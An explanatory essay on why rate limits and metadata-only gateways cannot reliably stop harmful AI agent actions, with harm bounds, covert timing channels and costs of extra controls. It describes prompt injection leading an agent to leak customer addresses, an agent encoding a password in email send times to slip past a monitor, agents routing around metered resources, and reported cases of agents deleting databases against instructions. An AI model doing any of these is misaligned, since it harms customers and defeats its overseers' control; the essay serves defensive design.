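Suppose the support agent sends two emails through the shop's mail server at the same time of day. Each is 2,000 bytes long and goes to a customer who has complained. The first apologises for a lost parcel. The second lists 30 other customers' home addresses, because the complaint it answers contained hidden instructions asking for them. A gateway that works from metadata alone has identical records of the two emails, so it has to admit both or refuse both.

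The same holds for whole runs. Take a harmless run and a harmful run that produce the same metadata for as long as the gateway treats them alike. The gateway bases each decision on its settings, its counters and the metadata so far. The proof is by induction:

1. Before the first request, the gateway's counters are the same in both runs.
2. The first request has the same metadata in both runs, so the gateway makes the same decision and updates its counters in the same way.
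3. If the first n decisions were the same, the counters still match. Request n + 1 has the same metadata in both runs, so decision n + 1 is the same too.

If the gateway makes some decisions at random, the same argument shows that it is equally likely to stop such a harmful run and its harmless counterpart. A limit that stops 90% of these harmful runs also stops 90% of their harmless counterparts. A better statistical test or a trained classifier can't improve on this, because the proof holds however the gateway uses the metadata to decide.

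Small differences in metadata help only a little. Suppose 5% of harmful runs contact a destination that harmless runs never use, and the other 95% match the normal pattern exactly. A limit that stops 1% of harmless runs can then stop at most about 6% of harmful ones.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion formally, noting that two runs can look identical to a monitor even if one leaks secrets. It also describes which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only allow or block requests. Apart from some technical conditions, such a rule must meet two requirements: whether a run breaks it must depend only on what the monitor observes, and every violation must become certain at some definite point in the run.

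A limit of 20 emails an hour meets both requirements. A rule against sending one customer's address to another customer fails the first if the monitor can't read the emails. A rule that the agent must eventually answer every complaint fails the second, because the agent could always answer later. Blocking requests also can't produce an answer that the agent never wrote.

### How much harm can remain

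The gateway can still limit the total. If it admits N actions and no action does more than h of harm, then:

total harm ≤ N × h

This follows from adding up the harm of each action. The earlier formula for the loss before a person intervenes is a special case in which a token bucket sets N. For the bound to hold, h has to include knock-on effects. If an agent leaks the two halves of a password in separate emails, the first may do no harm alone, but the second does all the harm of leaking the whole password.

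The bound is useful when one action can do only a little harm. The table assumes hourly limits of 20 emails and 10 refunds, and one permitted action of each other kind:

| Action | Most admitted in a day | Greatest harm of one action | Bound for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted email to one customer | 480 | 5 cents of lost goodwill | $24 |
| Refund of a $5 delivery charge | 240 | $5 | $1,200 |
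| False order for 10,000 kettles at $40 | 1 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Deletion of the order database | 1 | Possibly the whole business | Possibly the whole business |
| Message that leaks the payment account's key | 1 | All the money in the account | All the money in the account |

For spam and small payments, the shop can choose N to keep the total tolerable. If it can tolerate a loss of L, it should admit at most L/h actions. But if a single action can do more harm than L, L/h is below one and the only safe limit is zero, so the shop has to forbid the action or control it some other way.

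*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that operate a web browser, recommends rate limits against endless loops but warns that such limits "may not prevent a single high-impact action". *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, likewise concludes that rate limiting reduces the impact of a compromised agent but "cannot prevent a high-impact action". Neither paper tested this claim, but it hardly needs an experiment, since any limit above zero allows at least one action.

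A budget can still make a grave act less likely by giving the agent fewer opportunities. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) models this for a budget of K steps. Let p be the chance that a given step causes the harmful event, and q the chance that the run ends at that step for any reason, including the harmful event. If both stay constant:

chance of the harmful event within K steps = (p/q) × (1 − (1 − q)ᴷ)

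Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the wrong database and a 5% chance of finishing its task. With no budget, the chance of the deletion is about 0.2% per task. Reducing this to 0.1% would require a limit of 13 steps per task, which would cut off about half of the tasks. The paper warns that the formula fails if the chances change as the budget runs down, as they might if an agent takes more risks when it is short of steps.

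### Harm that the counts miss

*Bounded Loops* (2026) cites two reports of grave acts by agents, both from the AI Incident Database. In July 2025, an agent deleted a company's production database during a change freeze, although it had acknowledged the instruction not to touch production. In the other, an agent clearing a project's temporary files deleted an entire drive. Nothing between the agent and the system enforced the instruction in the first case or required confirmation in the second.

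*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, includes a similar example. The instructions began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, then reported success. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often agents do this.

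Another meter can help if a harmful action is also a large one. A cap on changed rows would stop an agent from deleting every order. But a command that removes a whole table may not report a row count, so the shop would have to forbid it separately. A size limit would not catch a leaked key, because the key is only a few bytes long.

An agent can also do harm without exceeding its normal volume. Suppose the support agent usually sends 15 emails an hour. If hostile text misleads it, it might still send 15, with 14 apologies and one list of addresses. A separate count for each recipient would help if the list went to a stranger, but not if it went to a customer who had complained.

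In slow accumulation, each action does negligible harm, but the total is significant. If the agent overpays five refunds a day by $2 each, the shop loses $3,650 a year. Smaller changes in the agent's activity take longer to detect, and spreading the overpayments over many customer accounts would hide them further. An annual refund budget would help a little. But if legitimate refunds come to about $100,000 a year and the shop sets the budget at $110,000 to allow for more refunds than usual in winter, the agent can still overpay by about $10,000.

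An agent can also do permitted work badly. If the complaint sorter files reports of a kettle that catches fire under "late delivery", it uses about as many tokens as it would for the right category. It may also miss a report entirely, and a limit can't make it process one. More meters on the agent wouldn't reveal these mistakes. The shop would have to compare the categories with the complaints, or notice later that customers are returning burnt kettles.

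Agents can shift their effort to a resource nobody counts. If the gateway limits emails, the support agent could put its messages in the order notes that the courier prints on each parcel. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes the same problem with budgets. It recommends limiting the cost of each call, the total for a session and the number of rounds, because enforcing one of these limits doesn't enforce the others. Adding a meter helps once the operator knows which resource to count, but the agent may find another uncounted resource.

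Finally, one small request can have large consequences outside the boundary. If the shop's newsletter has 40,000 subscribers and its own email address, the agent can reach them all by writing to that address once, and the gateway counts one email. Similarly, a short message to the warehouse's ordering system can start a purchase that the warehouse carries out with its own credentials. Limits on these other systems could help where another meter on the agent wouldn't. The newsletter server could require approval for any message to more than 100 people, and the warehouse could cap the size of orders.

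*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes earlier research that distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. Once the email has reached the newsletter server, the shop's gateway can neither prevent nor observe what the server does with it.

### Hidden channels

Computer scientists have known for decades that a program can send out information through something not meant to carry it. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The confinement problem is to prevent the program from passing that data to the program's owner. A leak is harder for the customer to detect than a calculation error, because it generally leaves no evidence such as a wrong answer.

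Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- Storage: the program can leave data in a file that its owner can read.
- Legitimate channels: the program's owner receives a copy of the bill, so the program can encode data in the amount.
- Covert channels: the program can vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program can measure the changes in speed.

Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into the channel. The operating system might have to slow the program down or add pointless disk reads to hide its real activity. Because this overhead could be high, Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, limiting how much information the channel can carry.

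An agent's permitted requests can form a covert channel too. Suppose an attacker controls the courier's mailbox and has misled the support agent into leaking a 20-byte password, or 160 bits. The agent may send up to 20 emails an hour, and the gateway inspects every word. The agent can then write perfectly innocent emails and encode the password in the times it sends them. The table shows how much it could send if the courier's mailbox recorded each arrival to the nearest second:

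| What the gateway does | What the agent can still choose | Bits per hour | Time to leak the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards each email at once | Up to 20 of the hour's 3,600 seconds | About 175 | 55 minutes |
| Releases at most one email at each of 20 fixed times | Whether to use each time | 20 | 8 hours |
| Releases the emails together once an hour | A number from 0 to 20 | 4.4 | 36 hours |
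| Always sends 20 at fixed times, adding dummy emails if necessary | Nothing about the number or timing | 0 | Impossible through this channel |

The bits per hour are the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns the agent can choose from. The last row is Lampson's masking, which has the drawback that the courier would receive 20 emails an hour even if the shop had nothing to say. The methods in the two rows above it reduce the channel's capacity, but one delays honest emails by up to three minutes and the other by up to an hour.

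Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every hidden channel in even a moderately complex system, and later efforts mostly went into managing the known ones. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, calls a channel's bandwidth "high" if it exceeds 100 bits a second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It lists bandwidths below 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings, and recommends being able to audit channels that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

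The email channel carries about one bit every 20 seconds even if the gateway forwards emails immediately, which is negligible by these standards but enough to leak a password in under an hour. Like a cap on bytes, reducing a channel's capacity protects large secrets much better than small ones.

Reducing a covert channel's capacity can also slow legitimate work. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". A later technique called fuzzy time, which makes the time that programs can observe less precise, slowed one computer by only 5% to 6%, according to a 1993 US government guide republished in *The Rainbow Books*. Running extra programs to add noise reduced the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75%, but they also took processing power from everyone else.

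The guide also considers auditing the channels without restricting them. Audit records generally can't reveal what leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it, and they often can't distinguish a leak from innocent activity. An operator who checks only the timing of an agent's emails would have the same difficulty.

For agents, *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) recommends capping the size and rate of a tool's output to deter hidden transfers. Such caps reduce capacity in the same way and don't require finding the hidden message first.

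### What more visibility would cost

To treat a harmful run differently from a harmless one, the gateway needs some information that differs between them. An operator can provide it in several ways:

| Added control | What it has to read | Cost in privacy | Cost in speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the value of each action | One field, such as the amount | The gateway learns what customers pay | A wait for approval above the cap | Holds up large honest payments and admits small false ones |
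| Permissions by operation type | The name of the operation | Very little | Almost none | Blocks honest uses of a forbidden operation |
| Delay before an irreversible act | The type of operation, and whatever a reviewer needs | Deleted data stays in storage for longer | Minutes to days | Fails if nobody checks in time |
| Inspection of a sample of messages | The full text of the sampled messages | Somebody or something reads private messages | Little, unless the messages wait for inspection | Misses most single acts and flags some honest messages |

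A value cap makes h small enough for the harm bound to be useful. If the gateway caps refunds at $50 each and admits ten an hour, the agent can cost the shop at most $500 an hour. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends such a ceiling for financial agents, with a person reviewing anything above it, however confident the agent is. It also warns that many actions just below the ceiling could do great damage, so the shop needs both the value cap and the rate limit.

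The cap depends on having a reliable value for each action. *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring* (2009) gives the example of an auction site that requires winners to pay what they bid. If a buyer pays through an outside service and the site doesn't know the amount, it can't tell whether the buyer complied. Many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, have no price. A false order can also state a price much too low, so the gateway should look up prices itself.

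Permissions set by action type can reduce N to zero for the worst actions. The support agent doesn't need to delete tables, so the shop can remove that ability without reading any messages. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) suggests enforcing this in the operating system, which can intercept the calls behind a destructive command and block them or require outside confirmation. This works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. But permission to send emails lets the agent send both the apology and the list of addresses. Shapira and colleagues also note that permissions tight enough to stop attacks may stop legitimate work.

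If the shop requires confirmation for some actions, the gateway should decide which ones. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to summarise a web page and handle the task "end-to-end". Instructions hidden in the page led the agent to post an embarrassing comment from the user's account without asking first. It was much harder to get the agent to post without asking when the user's request didn't include "end-to-end".

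Hossain and colleagues rate human approval as the most effective of six kinds of defence but the hardest to scale. They base these ratings on their judgement of the literature, not on measurements.

Delays give people time to stop an act they would otherwise discover too late. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, proves that detection can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the act. That assumption no longer applies if the shop holds large supplier orders for a day before sending them, because a reviewer can intercept them during that day.

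The shop can make data deletions reversible. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy before any destructive change so the operator can restore the data later. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an agent that responds to cyberattacks, lets the agent take only reversible measures on its own and requires it to supply a script for undoing each one. Neither approach can recall an email that has reached an outsider. The shop would have to hold the email before sending it, and the delay would help only if a person or a program checked the text in the meantime.

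Checking a random sample of messages intrudes less on privacy than checking all of them. If the shop inspects a share s of messages, and an inspection recognises a harmful message with probability d, then the chance of catching at least one of k harmful messages from the agent is 1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ.

If the shop inspects 5% of emails and recognises 80% of harmful ones, it has a 4% chance of catching a single stolen list but a 98% chance of catching at least one of a hundred. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect harm that builds up over many emails, but it is unlikely to stop a single grave act. At 480 emails a day, the shop would read 24. If inspection wrongly flags 1% of honest emails, the shop would get about one false alarm every four days, compared with nearly five a day if it read everything.

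The inspector can also be wrong in other ways. Shapira and colleagues warn that attackers can reword hostile instructions to get past programs that look for them. They suggest a separate model that receives only the user's task and the agent's proposed action, so hostile web pages can't mislead it. This design also exposes less private text, but they didn't test the design.

An inspector that reads every message will still miss some harm, because the proof about metadata applies equally to text. If the agent orders 500 kettles, the order has the same wording whether the shop has run out or already has 2,000 in the warehouse. To tell the two cases apart, the inspector would also need the stock records.
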